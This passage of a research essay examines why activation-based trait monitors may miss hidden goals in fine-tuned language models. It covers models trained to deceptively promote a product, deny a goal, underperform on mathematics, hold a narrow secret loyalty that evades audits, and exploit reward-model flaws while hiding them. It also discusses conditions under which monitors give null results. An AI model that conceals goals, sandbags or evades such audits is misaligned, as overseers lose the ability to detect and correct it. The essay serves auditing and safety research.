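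The circularity affects positive and negative results from trait vectors differently. If verified models are unusually easy to detect, a trait monitor that catches them might still miss a better-hidden goal. But if the monitor detects nothing in a verified model, in a context where the model demonstrably holds the goal, it has failed under relatively easy conditions. That null result would be much more informative than one from an unverified model.

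### A goal that depends on the customer

The models from Cooney and colleagues are supposed to hold their beliefs in every conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model, also based on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose goal depends on a line in the system prompt that gives the user's tier, either enterprise or free. The model steers enterprise users who ask about graphics processors towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies doing so. For free users, it should behave like the original model.

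They trained it by distillation, in which a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher, here the original model with a system prompt. In enterprise conversations, the teacher's prompt contained the hidden goal and an instruction to deny it. In free-tier conversations, the teacher's prompt was identical to the student's and mentioned no goal. The student's prompt never contained the goal, so the student had to learn the behaviour from the tier line.

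On new questions about graphics processors, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users in 158 of 159 cases and to free users in none. It denied having the goal in all 92 scored interrogations on the enterprise tier and all 90 on the free tier. The lie probe separated the false enterprise denials from honest denials of other goals with an AUC of 99.7%, and caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. On the free tier, the AUC was 75% and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials.

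Hollinsworth and colleagues tentatively suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the fine-tuning has little effect when the tier line says "free". Training pushed the free-tier model to imitate the original model, which truthfully denies having a goal, so we should expect its activations to look honest whether or not it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a persona.

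The separation may also be incomplete. The model is supposed to reveal its goal when an enterprise user gives a password. On the free tier, it revealed the goal in one of 100 tests and recited the Bird Labs instructions, so it can at least occasionally access the information there. An AUC of 75% is also well above chance, though some of that could come from differences in subject between the questions about Bird Labs and those about other goals. The two AUCs aren't strictly comparable because the researchers used the chain of thought to select the enterprise denials but applied no such filter on the free tier.

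Asking the free-tier model what it would recommend to an enterprise customer would test the persona reading more directly. If it predicts that it would promote Bird Labs, it has the relevant knowledge, and "I have no hidden goal" is true only of the current conversation. If it confidently predicts an impartial answer, its denial is more likely to be sincere.

On either reading, a trait monitor run on free-tier conversations would measure something close to the original model. A null result would be correct for those conversations and would provide no evidence about enterprise ones. But conditional goals may be less cleanly separated in a model that schemes than in this example. Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal across many contexts, so that it can follow a coherent strategy. Such a model would be aware of its goal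 in free-tier conversations too.

### The mathematics model and the previous turn

Verifying a belief in one context doesn't establish it in another. On nearly every new problem, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming, yet Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe barely detected the Qwen 3.6 version's lies about this. Its AUC was 63%, and it caught 5% of the lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worse on this model than on the other seven tested.

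Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right, because the model doesn't necessarily believe that it has the goal when someone asks about it without relevant context. To test this, they gave the model a mathematics question, left its deliberately wrong answer in the conversation, and then asked about the goal. The AUC rose to 93%. Putting an example of the hidden behaviour in the previous turn also raised the AUC for the other seven models, but by less.

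I'm not persuaded this shows that the model lacked the belief. The 63% test included only lies whose chain of thought showed the hidden goal, so the model had written that it underperforms on English mathematics just before denying it. That is hard to reconcile with not believing it. The researchers removed this reasoning before reading the activations, so the probe may have measured the model in a different state from the one in which it lied. But the AUC was still only 70% in a separate comparison that kept the reasoning.

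The 93% test also has a confound. The false denials all followed a turn in which the model displayed its hidden behaviour, whereas the honest denials followed tasks related to goals it doesn't have. The probe might have responded partly to the wrong mathematics answer rather than to the lie, especially since its training data consisted of falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation. A better control would ask about an absent goal immediately after the same wrong answer. If the probe's score also rose for that honest denial, the improvement would have little to do with belief.

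A trait monitor may miss a signal that appears after the model has acted on its goal if the auditor asks about the goal only at the start of a conversation. An auditor who measures after a wrong or flattering answer needs a reference conversation with the same preceding text, because the answer itself may shift the projection.

### Loyalty to one politician

Activation conditions can be much narrower than a customer tier. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three Qwen 2.5 models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already holds extreme views that favour that politician. The training data included conversations with less extreme users and conversations about other politicians, in which the model refused. Training also penalised departures from the original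 model on ordinary conversations.

The harmful behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. The models behaved properly in 97.5% to 98.5% of conversations when the user wasn't extreme, and in 99% to 100% when the politician was a different one. A 7B model trained without the contrasting examples behaved properly in only 78% and 81%, respectively, so much of the loyalty's narrowness came from those examples.

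On ordinary conversations, the fine-tuned models were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged less than 0.006 nats between their next-token probabilities. The probability of any set of next tokens therefore differed by at most about 5.5 percentage points on average. Ordinary conversations would give a trait monitor very little basis for flagging these models, although the small divergence doesn't prove that trait projections would stay the same.

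Lamerton and Roger tested only methods that rely on the models' text. Five fixed techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it, exposed the loyalty only when the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Knowing the activation condition alone was not enough. The tests measured only behaviour, so the models may have failed to confess either because they were concealing the loyalty or because they did not know they had it.

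An auditor could in principle try every combination of politician and condition, but with 200 possible politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 automated conversations per combination, this would take 200,000 conversations. Even the right combination may not activate the goal. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the three models showed the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of conversations, and the untrained 1.5B model produced similar-looking responses in 70%. The auditor therefore has to check each conversation for the behaviour, and compare it with the original model's responses, before treating it as a goal-active context.

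### Checklist before explaining a null result

An auditor should complete these checks before asking why a goal that the model does hold left the trait projections unchanged.

1. Read the responses that produced the measurements and mark those in which the goal affected what the model did. If there are none, the auditor has not yet measured a goal-active context.
2. Record the system prompt, user details, language and preceding turns. Change each one that could plausibly control the goal, and measure again.
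3. Find evidence of the goal that doesn't come from the trait monitor. Tasks that depend on the hidden fact without asking about it are better evidence than a confession.
4. Collect that evidence in the same kind of context as the trait readings. Evidence from mathematics problems doesn't establish what the model represents when it answers questions about itself.
5. Change the situation so that a model with the goal would have a reason to act differently. If nothing changes, treat the behaviour as a possible reflex.
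6. Put the same questions to the original model. If it confesses nearly as often, the audited model's confessions are not evidence of a belief.
7. Avoid planting the belief while testing for it. Cooney and colleagues warn against starting the model's answer with words that contain part of the secret, and against retraining on data that could teach the goal again.
8. Read the activations with the model's reasoning still in place, or save them while the model is writing.
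9. Match the preceding text when comparing true and false denials, so that a wrong answer or an unusual prompt doesn't create the difference.
10. State which contexts passed these checks, and restrict the search for an explanation to them. Where the model didn't hold the goal, the normal reading was correct and needs no further explanation.

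## First explanation: the goal is a learned policy or knowledge, not character

Suppose the auditor has used a working monitor in a context where the goal is active, and the readings are still normal. The simplest explanation is that the goal is a rule the model learned to follow, or comes from facts it learned to act on, rather than a character trait. If so, training left the Assistant's character roughly as it was, and the trait vectors have nothing to detect.

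### Policies, knowledge and traits

A model that puts chocolate in sushi might have a conditional policy of including chocolate whenever the user asks for a recipe. To follow it, the model has to recognise the request and produce the ingredient, so its activations should represent both recipes and chocolate. Any model writing the same recipe would also represent both, and the activations may contain little else of interest.

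Alternatively, the model might act on learned knowledge that graders reward chocolate in recipes, together with a general rule to do whatever graders reward. It would need both, because a model can know what graders like without acting on it. If this explanation is right, some representation of graders should be active while the model writes the recipe, and its behaviour should change if it learns that graders have a new preference.

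Or the Assistant might have become a character who is eager to please. That is a trait, a general disposition, so it should change the activations in a similar way on most replies, including those that have nothing to do with food.

We can make the difference more precise. Let $\Delta h(x)$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's activation on a text $x$, and write

$$\Delta h(x) = b + r(x),$$

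where $b$ is the average change over ordinary texts and $r(x)$ is the part specific to $x$, which averages to zero. The mean projection shift on those texts is $\langle b, v\rangle/\lVert v\rVert$ for a trait vector $v$, so $r(x)$ has no effect on it. A change of character is mostly a change in $b$. As *Where is the Mind?* points out, a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights often used for fine-tuning) can learn to add a constant vector to the residual stream, and if that vector points along a trait direction, the fine-tuning is equivalent to steering. A conditional policy is mostly a change in $r(x)$.

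On goal-active prompts, $r(x)$ no longer averages to zero, but it affects the reading only if it has a component along $v$. The extraction method makes this unlikely for a policy or a piece of knowledge, because the responses with and without the trait answer the same questions, so their subject matter mostly cancels. A flattery vector is left with what flattering replies on many subjects have in common, which is unlikely to include an ingredient or a fact about graders. The null result could therefore persist even if every prompt were goal-active.

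Direction mismatch, by contrast, is the case where $b$ is large and trait-like but perpendicular to every vector in the monitor.

### Teaching a model to please its reward model

The best case for testing this distinction is in Anthropic's auditing study, which built a model that seeks high scores from a reward model. A reward model learns to imitate human ratings and then scores a chatbot's answers. Developers often use one to train chatbots, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

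The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models. For example, the fictional reward models prefer Python variables in the wrong naming style, penalise health advice that recommends seeing a doctor, and prefer German answers that ask the user for a tip. A language model wrote 522,670 documents, including news articles, company memos and paper abstracts, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these flaws. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents. This training raised the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 42% to 90%.

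The next stage taught the model to use this knowledge. The researchers prompted it to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in a scratchpad. They then fine-tuned the model on the answers alone, without the prompt or the planning. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting 47 of the flaws and to penalise it heavily for mentioning flaws in reward models. They held out the other five flaws, so neither stage deliberately taught the model to exploit them.

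The table shows how often the model exploited a flaw when the conversation gave it the opportunity.

| Stage | 47 trained flaws | 5 held-out flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates aren't zero because ordinary models sometimes do these things anyway. Some normal recipes contain chocolate.

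The held-out column matters most. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the documents' claim that reward models favour them, so a model that had learned 47 separate rules would not be expected to start complimenting users in Chinese, one of the held-out behaviours. When the researchers skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, exploitation of the held-out flaws rose only from 17% to 20%. The generalisation therefore depended mostly on knowledge from the documents.

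After training on the documents, the model knew about the flaws but hardly exploited them more than before, so the exploitation didn't depend on knowledge alone. However, this separation is partly an artefact of the tag that the researchers put before each document to keep the finished model from reproducing the documents spontaneously. When they left the tag out, the documents alone did increase exploitation.

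A second test used the prompt to introduce new reward-model flaws. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour, for example, the word "riveting", and then answered a question about a different article. To check that the model hadn't just become suggestible, the researchers ran the same test with articles about the preferences of mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and language learners. Before fine-tuning, the model followed reward models' reported preferences about as often as it followed those of the other groups on average. During fine-tuning, it came to follow the reward models' preferences more often than the others. A model that only repeated rewarded behaviours wouldn't show this increase.

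The evidence for a general objective is good, but it has some weaknesses. The fine-tuning data accidentally included a few examples of the held-out behaviours, although a version without supervised fine-tuning also generalised. The difference on new flaws also rose somewhat in the model that never saw the documents, and the researchers don't know why.

It is less clear how the model holds the objective. Under Anthropic's definition, a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including new ones, even if it doesn't represent the objective internally. The tests rule out a mere list of learned habits, but "do what reward models like" could still be a general policy that draws on knowledge, or a trait of the Assistant.

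### How three teams found the objective

The researchers gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. To succeed, a team had to attribute a strange behaviour to the flaws in reward models and identify more than 90% of the flaws. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, including a corpus in which one document in 10,000 concerned the flaws, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

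The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used a tool described below to examine which internal features became active. One of these features led the team to the documents. Another team combined the same tool with prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, and took 31 researcher-hours. The third team took 10 researcher-hours and used prefilling to make the model continue a sentence about what it should remember not to mention. Some of the replies referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found a document by searching for a fictional person's name that kept recurring.

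In every successful case, the breakthrough was finding out what the model knew. The model would list all 52 flaws for anyone who knew to ask about the Oxford study, because it was hiding only the connection between the flaws and its own behaviour. The team without data asked the model to rate its own sycophancy and got the high score mentioned earlier, but this didn't lead them to the objective. They also couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model directly to show each quirk, so they couldn't tell whether it had an objective or a collection of policies.

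The game probably made knowledge look more useful than it would be in a real audit. Anthropic acknowledges that real objectives may never appear explicitly in the training data. If reinforcement learning produced a goal without any documents describing it, an auditor might have no comparable body of facts to find.

### Why a flattery vector might not respond

A standard sycophancy vector may miss a model that panders to its reward model, even though Anthropic calls this objective "RM-sycophancy". Anthropic defines sycophancy towards any target as acting in ways the model expects that target to prefer, but the standard vector comes from replies that please the *user*. The two kinds of sycophancy may correspond to different directions in the model's activations.

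Suppose a sycophancy vector has three perpendicular components: 2 units of acting to please someone, 3 units of attention to the user's opinions, and 6 units of warm, agreeable language. Its length is 7. Training that raises all three by one unit shifts the projection onto the vector by $(2+3+6)/7 \approx 1.6$. Training that raises only the first shifts it by $2/7 \approx 0.3$. If that training also reduces warm language by a third of a unit, the shift is zero.

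These numbers are invented, but the list of flaws suggests that something similar could happen. Fifteen of the 52 flaws concern programming style. A few would please the user, such as the compliments in Chinese or the model saying it enjoyed reading a text it has summarised. Others would annoy or even harm the user, such as asking for tips or failing to recommend a doctor. A sycophancy vector might read high on some of these prompts and low on others, and average near zero. Even a high reading on the Chinese prompts might reflect only the compliments in the text, not the model's reason for giving them.

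However, the model might have a general eagerness to please that includes pleasing reward models. In the example above, that would mean a much larger first component. The test with new flaws can't settle this. The articles also described users' preferences, but Anthropic left users out of the baseline because it expected a chat model to treat them specially. The score therefore shows that the model favours reward models over physicists, but not whether it favours them over users.

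A normal reading on a *dishonesty* vector would be harder to explain. The model plausibly knows that its excuse for the chocolate is false, so we might expect the excuse to resemble other lies. The first explanation can account for a normal reading only if the denial is reflexive or sincere. Anthropic briefly tried steering the model with honesty-related features but found it ineffective for the audit. This is slight evidence that a general honesty trait doesn't control the secret, but the researchers say they didn't study the technique closely enough to be confident.

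### Reward-model features in the Assistant's representation

The same study contains the best evidence *against* the first explanation. It comes from sparse autoencoders, the tool that two of the teams used. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to approximate each activation $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(h) \ge 0.$$

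Each $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training penalises the autoencoder for making many features active at once, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given activation. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, whereas a trait vector can only measure a trait that someone thought to name. They work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

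After the game, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with a million features on activations from a middle layer. The researchers then examined the marker at the start of the model's turn, where they hypothesized that the model stores information about the Assistant. Across 100 ordinary user questions, 83 features were active on more than 90% of these markers. Two of them were about flaws in reward models and were active on 96% and 91% of the markers. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes this knowledge as "baked into" the model's representation of the assistant.

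Information about reward models was present at the start of nearly every reply, even though the questions were generic. We would not expect this from a narrow conditional policy. In the notation above, it is a change in $b$.

However, knowledge can be active all the time without being a trait. About 55% of the fine-tuning examples (40,901 of 74,177) had answers that exploited at least one flaw. If reward-model preferences are relevant to more than half of all conversations, a model that acts on them might well retrieve them at the start of nearly every reply. The features would then represent what the Assistant knows, or what the model is about to use, rather than what the Assistant is like. It would help to repeat the count on the model that had read the documents but hadn't yet learned to exploit the flaws. If the two features were already active on nearly every marker in that model, they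 would have little to do with the objective.

The measurement also warrants caution. The researchers formed their hypothesis about the marker only after noticing a reward-model feature there. They also used an autoencoder trained on the corpus that contained the documents, which may have made such features easier to find. Autoencoders trained partly on chat data had produced worse features.

Another concern is that the autoencoder might have detected only a similarity in subject, since the fastest team's prompt and the documents were both about an AI with concerning behaviours. When the researchers used that prompt as a query in an ordinary search that compares texts by meaning, without using the audited model, a relevant document ranked 20th. Anthropic explains that the search failed when the query was an omelette recipe containing chocolate, but the autoencoder still found active reward-model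 features. We would expect this if the model was acting on knowledge, since nothing in the recipe is about reward models.

The researchers also tested whether the features affected the behaviour by increasing and decreasing each one and measuring the change in the probability of the chocolate. A reward-model feature had the fifth-largest effect in the dictionary. For some behaviours, though, increasing these features made the behaviour much less likely, so the ranking ignores the sign of the effect. The researchers also chose the ranking's settings after seeing which worked. I think this is reasonable evidence that the features were involved in the behaviour, but it doesn't explain how.

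The autoencoder results make a pure policy unlikely for this model. They are consistent both with knowledge that the model acts on and with a goal that is partly written into the Assistant's character. A sycophancy vector might not respond in either case, because its reading depends on how far $d_i$ points along $v$ for the reward-model features. If the goal is part of the character and these $d_i$ overlap little with $v$, the null result is a direction mismatch.

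### What the persona selection model claims

Whether a goal can exist outside the Assistant's character is partly a theoretical dispute. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the most developed case for explaining behaviour through character. They argue that a language model, by learning to predict text, learns to simulate the people and characters in that text. The Assistant is one of these characters, so on their account most of what users see is its behaviour, just as dialogue in a novel follows from who is speaking.

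According to the theory, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. A person who inserts security flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code should produce broad misbehaviour, and it does. If the prompt explicitly requests insecure code, the same answer shows only that the character follows instructions, and the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear.

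Facts can also shape the character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. The documents about reward models may have worked similarly, since they said that language models learn to exploit the reward models' flaws. On this theory, the model learned from the documents what AI assistants are like, and fine-tuning confirmed that the description applied to this Assistant. If so, knowledge and character are much harder to separate than the first explanation suggests.

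But a character, as Marks and colleagues describe it, includes beliefs, preferences and goals as well as personality traits. Anthropic compares a hidden-objective model to a corporate spy who does the job well while pursuing a secret agenda. A novelist writing such a spy has to keep track of her mission but doesn't have to make her rude or cruel. So even if the theory is correct and the hidden goal belongs to the Assistant, vectors for "evil" and "sycophancy" could still give normal readings.

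There is some evidence that preferences have their own representation. *Where is the Mind?* describes a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues (2026), that tracks how much the current character likes a task. In the default Assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it is strongly active for phishing. Searching for a hidden goal with a direction like this might work better than using a list of personality traits, although liking a type of task is still quite different from having a concealed objective.

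The theory makes a prediction about deception that could be shown false. Marks and colleagues expect a model to represent a deceptive Assistant much as it represents deceptive people in its training text, and they are optimistic about monitoring a chosen set of traits that includes deception. If the Assistant knowingly lies about its goal, a good deception vector should respond. A null result would count against the theory, unless the vector was poor or the Assistant didn't know it was lying.

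### Goals outside the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. Their main argument for completeness is that a model that can already simulate goal-directed characters has little need to develop another source of goals. Training tends to reuse what a model has already learned, and developers mostly train for answers that a helpful person could have written. But networks that start from random weights, with no characters to draw on, can learn superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Longer training after the initial text prediction also gives a language model more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour without one. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory didn't get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they expect this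 could change.

The score-seeking model had only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which seems too few to build a sophisticated agent from scratch but could easily be enough to teach a policy.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of where goals might come from. The first two columns of the table follow their descriptions, and I inferred the predictions in the third.

| View | Where a hidden goal would be | Expected trait readings when the goal is active |
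|---|---|---|
| Operating system: the model is a neutral simulator | In the Assistant, apart from simple additions such as a content filter | Personality traits may look normal. Dishonesty should rise when the Assistant knowingly lies |
| Router: a simple mechanism chooses which character replies | In the choice of character | Possibly normal for every character, including on dishonesty |
| Actor: another human-like character plays the Assistant | In the character behind the Assistant | The actor's traits may be detectable, but the vectors may mostly measure the part it plays |
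| Narrative: the model simulates a story with its own direction | In the plot | Normal until the story turns |
| Shoggoth: the model has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask | Outside every character | Normal, even for a dangerous goal |

On the router view, a system can deceive people without any character lying. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so a perfect dishonesty vector would give a normal reading even though the model as a whole has the information. An auditor might do better to look for the switch, since Bob presumably wouldn't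 know about anything else after 2020 either.

Direct evidence about these views is limited. Outside the chat format, trained models usually continue text much as they did before they became assistants, which counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. But Marks and colleagues also describe a prompt in which the user flips a coin to decide whether the Assistant will do a probability problem or help poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with the outcome leading to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many such prompts, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability before assistant training. The Assistant's preferences had apparently spread to text that the Assistant wasn't writing. They might have become preferences of the model as a whole or spread to the other characters it simulates.

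When Anthropic had the score-seeking model write both sides of a conversation, the "user" revealed information about the flaws in 11 of 900 conversations and the Assistant in 2. When the model instead completed a sentence about why an assistant was behaving strangely, it gave the true reason in 57 of 500 attempts. This suggests that the knowledge was available to the whole model, but that mainly the Assistant kept it secret. The documents may have exaggerated the effect, however, because the model also mentioned the flaws in 12 of 500 texts written from an empty prompt.

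If that division is right, a trait monitor is more likely to detect the concealment than the goal. Normal readings for "evil" and "sycophancy" do little to distinguish between the views in the table, because all of them allow a polite Assistant alongside a hidden goal. Testing a dishonesty vector on denials that the Assistant verifiably knows to be false would be more informative.

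## Fine-tuning that changes behaviour without moving a persona direction

If a hidden goal can be a learned policy, training should be able to teach a model a bad habit without changing its character. Research on emergent misalignment tests this indirectly, because the same harmful data sometimes makes a model broadly misaligned and sometimes doesn't. In the most controlled comparison, Drake and Eberstadt (2026, *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*) trained one model on the same data by two methods and measured whether each moved its activations towards a misaligned persona.

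### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Most of a language model's parameters are in large weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + c\,BA.$$

Here $c$ is a scaling constant. If $W$ has 5,120 rows and columns, then $B$ is $5{,}120 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 5{,}120$, where $r$ is called the rank. At rank 32, the correction has about 330,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 26 million in the full matrix. At rank 1 it has 10,240.

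The restriction is easiest to see at rank 1, where $B$ is a single column $u$ and $A$ is a single row $w$. For an input $x$, the correction adds $c\,(w \cdot x)\,u$, so the input affects only which multiple of $u$ is added. If that multiple is roughly constant, this is the steering-like case described earlier. A model has many such matrices, so even rank-1 training can produce fairly complicated behaviour. But low rank makes a general shift in the activations easy to learn, and makes it harder to learn a policy that depends on fine details of the input.

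### Training on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As a control, they used the same requests with safe code. They then asked the models eight general questions unrelated to programming. A response counted as broadly misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

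After LoRA training at rank 32, 3.4% of responses were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. The difference held across four training seeds and when training started from the base model, which had no assistant training.

For the persona direction, Drake and Eberstadt took the difference in mean activation between misaligned and aligned responses. Write $\hat{P}$ for this direction, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to the mean activation on a fixed set of prompts. The measure is the cosine between them:

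$$\cos(\Delta, \hat{P}) = \frac{\langle \Delta, \hat{P} \rangle}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

The value for a persona direction is positive if fine-tuning moves the model towards the persona and negative if it moves the model away. Random directions give values near zero.

| Training on insecure code | Broadly misaligned responses | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
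| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

(The LoRA percentages come from a single series of runs, so the rank-32 figure differs from the 3.4% above.)

Even at rank 1, the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the change. The positive cosines also result partly from how the researchers estimated the direction, since they took it from LoRA models that had become misaligned. That doesn't apply to the negative cosine, because the fully fine-tuned model wasn't used to estimate the direction.

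The full fine-tuning result isn't strictly a null. Full fine-tuning lowered the projection by 16.1 units, about as much as rank-1 LoRA raised it (15.1), because it moved the activations about 1.75 times as far overall. A monitor that flags unusual values in either direction would probably flag both models, but one that flags only increases would miss the fully fine-tuned model.

Full fine-tuning on secure code had almost the same effect as on insecure code. Over four seeds, the mean cosine was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The movement away from the persona seems to come from the training method rather than the flaws in the code. If an auditor used the secure-code model as the reference, the insecure-code model would show roughly no shift along this direction, which is a real null result. With the original model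 as the reference, the general decrease could mask a small increase caused by a goal.

### Did the fully fine-tuned model learn the habit?

This null result is relevant to hidden goals only if the fully fine-tuned model learned to write insecure code, because otherwise there was no insecure behaviour for the persona direction to miss. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the model built a dedicated circuit for insecure code, but their evidence is weak. At the end of training, the model's insecure-code rate was 10.8%, compared with 9.7% for the control model, which was trained on secure code. At one earlier checkpoint, the control had the higher rate, 17.2% against 10.6%.

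The average security score of the code is somewhat better evidence. From the second checkpoint on, the insecure-code model always scored lower, by about 8 points on average. But there was only one training run of each kind, and the code appears to come from replies to the eight general questions. Asking both models to write programs would be a better test.

With another model, Gemma-2-27B, the researchers did use prompts that forced it to write code. Training on insecure code roughly doubled the share of insecure programs, from about 10% to 21%. Broadly misaligned responses rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. So a model can apparently learn to write insecure code with little broad misbehaviour. However, the researchers measured only behaviour here, so we can't tell whether the persona direction moved.

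Qwen's misalignment rate might be low only because the model answers many general questions with code after full fine-tuning, which leaves it fewer opportunities to write something misaligned in prose. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt prompted a fully fine-tuned coding version of Qwen to reason before answering. The share of prose responses rose from 26% to about 90%, but fewer than 2% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

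The researchers also considered whether the model had adopted the persona early in training and then suppressed it. The model gave almost no misaligned responses at any checkpoint, including an early one where most responses were still prose. When they kept only the largest components of the weight update, the cosine stayed negative. Both results suggest that full fine-tuning never moved this model towards the persona.

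### The shortcut account

Drake and Eberstadt think the misaligned persona is a shortcut for fitting the data. A malicious character is somewhat more likely to write flawed code, so moving the model towards that character reduces the training loss. Low-rank training has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it relies on the persona instead. Full fine-tuning can build that mechanism, and the persona is then no longer useful.

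To test this, they measured how the loss changes when a small amount of the persona direction is added to the activations. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so adding the persona reduced the loss, while a random direction had a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning, the persona's slope was −0.004, so the shortcut had almost no effect on the loss. However, the slope before fine-tuning was also −0.37 on *secure* code, so most of the benefit had little to do with the flaws in the insecure code.

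Results from other models also challenge this account. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that full fine-tuning on insecure code does make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that GPT-4o might represent insecure code as closer to general misalignment, so that even full fine-tuning would produce both insecure code and broad misalignment. They can't measure this distance in GPT-4o, and unless someone measures it before training, the account fits either outcome. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, LoRA training on insecure code produced little broad misalignment at any rank, so low capacity alone isn't enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

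### Bad medical advice

Full fine-tuning sometimes does change the persona. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 22% of its responses to the general questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good advice. Removing the model's own persona direction from its activations reduced the rate of misaligned responses from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. They argue that bad medical advice is already close to general misalignment, so a model that learns to give it becomes broadly misaligned whatever its capacity.

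They then tried steering a 7B model away from the persona while it trained on the medical data. The misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%, even though this steering might be expected to lower it. The increase was 23 to 27 percentage points in each of three training seeds. Steering in random directions instead gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

Suppose, for example, that fitting the medical data requires 3 units of the persona direction. If the researcher subtracts 2 units throughout training, the weights have to supply 5. When the subtraction stops, the model has 5 units instead of 3. To prevent a trait, Chen and colleagues instead add the trait vector during training, so that the weights have to supply less of it.

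In the medical case, training replaced what the steering removed. This is evidence that the persona mediates the behaviour, because we would not expect training to replace it if the persona were irrelevant to fitting the data. But steering towards the persona during training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment, at least in a single run of a 7B model. A persona direction can apparently be involved in a behaviour without being enough to produce it.

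### Removing the persona throughout training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides stronger evidence for mediation. Nadaf extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful, so the difference in activations came from the description. Four unrelated domains, including code and sports, gave similar directions.

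Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice with LoRA while removing these directions from its activations on every forward pass. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned responses up to 45.4% of the time while nearly all its responses stayed coherent.

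These results make it hard to dismiss persona directions as a side effect of misalignment. But the intervention also removed the bad advice the model was supposed to learn. The model's adherence to the trained behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have prevented the model from representing a bad character at all. The adherence measure also uses the same alignment score as the main result, so the two can't vary independently.

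Removing the directions was less effective after training. When Nadaf removed them from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may depend on other directions, or removing them may have a weaker effect at that stage.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a similar intervention on insecure code, removing their single persona direction during LoRA training. Among coherent prose responses, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The insecure-code rate was 8.0%, compared with 10.4%, and they conclude that the model kept its ability to write insecure code. However, 8.0% is no higher than the rate for the fully fine-tuned secure-code model, so it isn't clear how much of that ability the model had learned.

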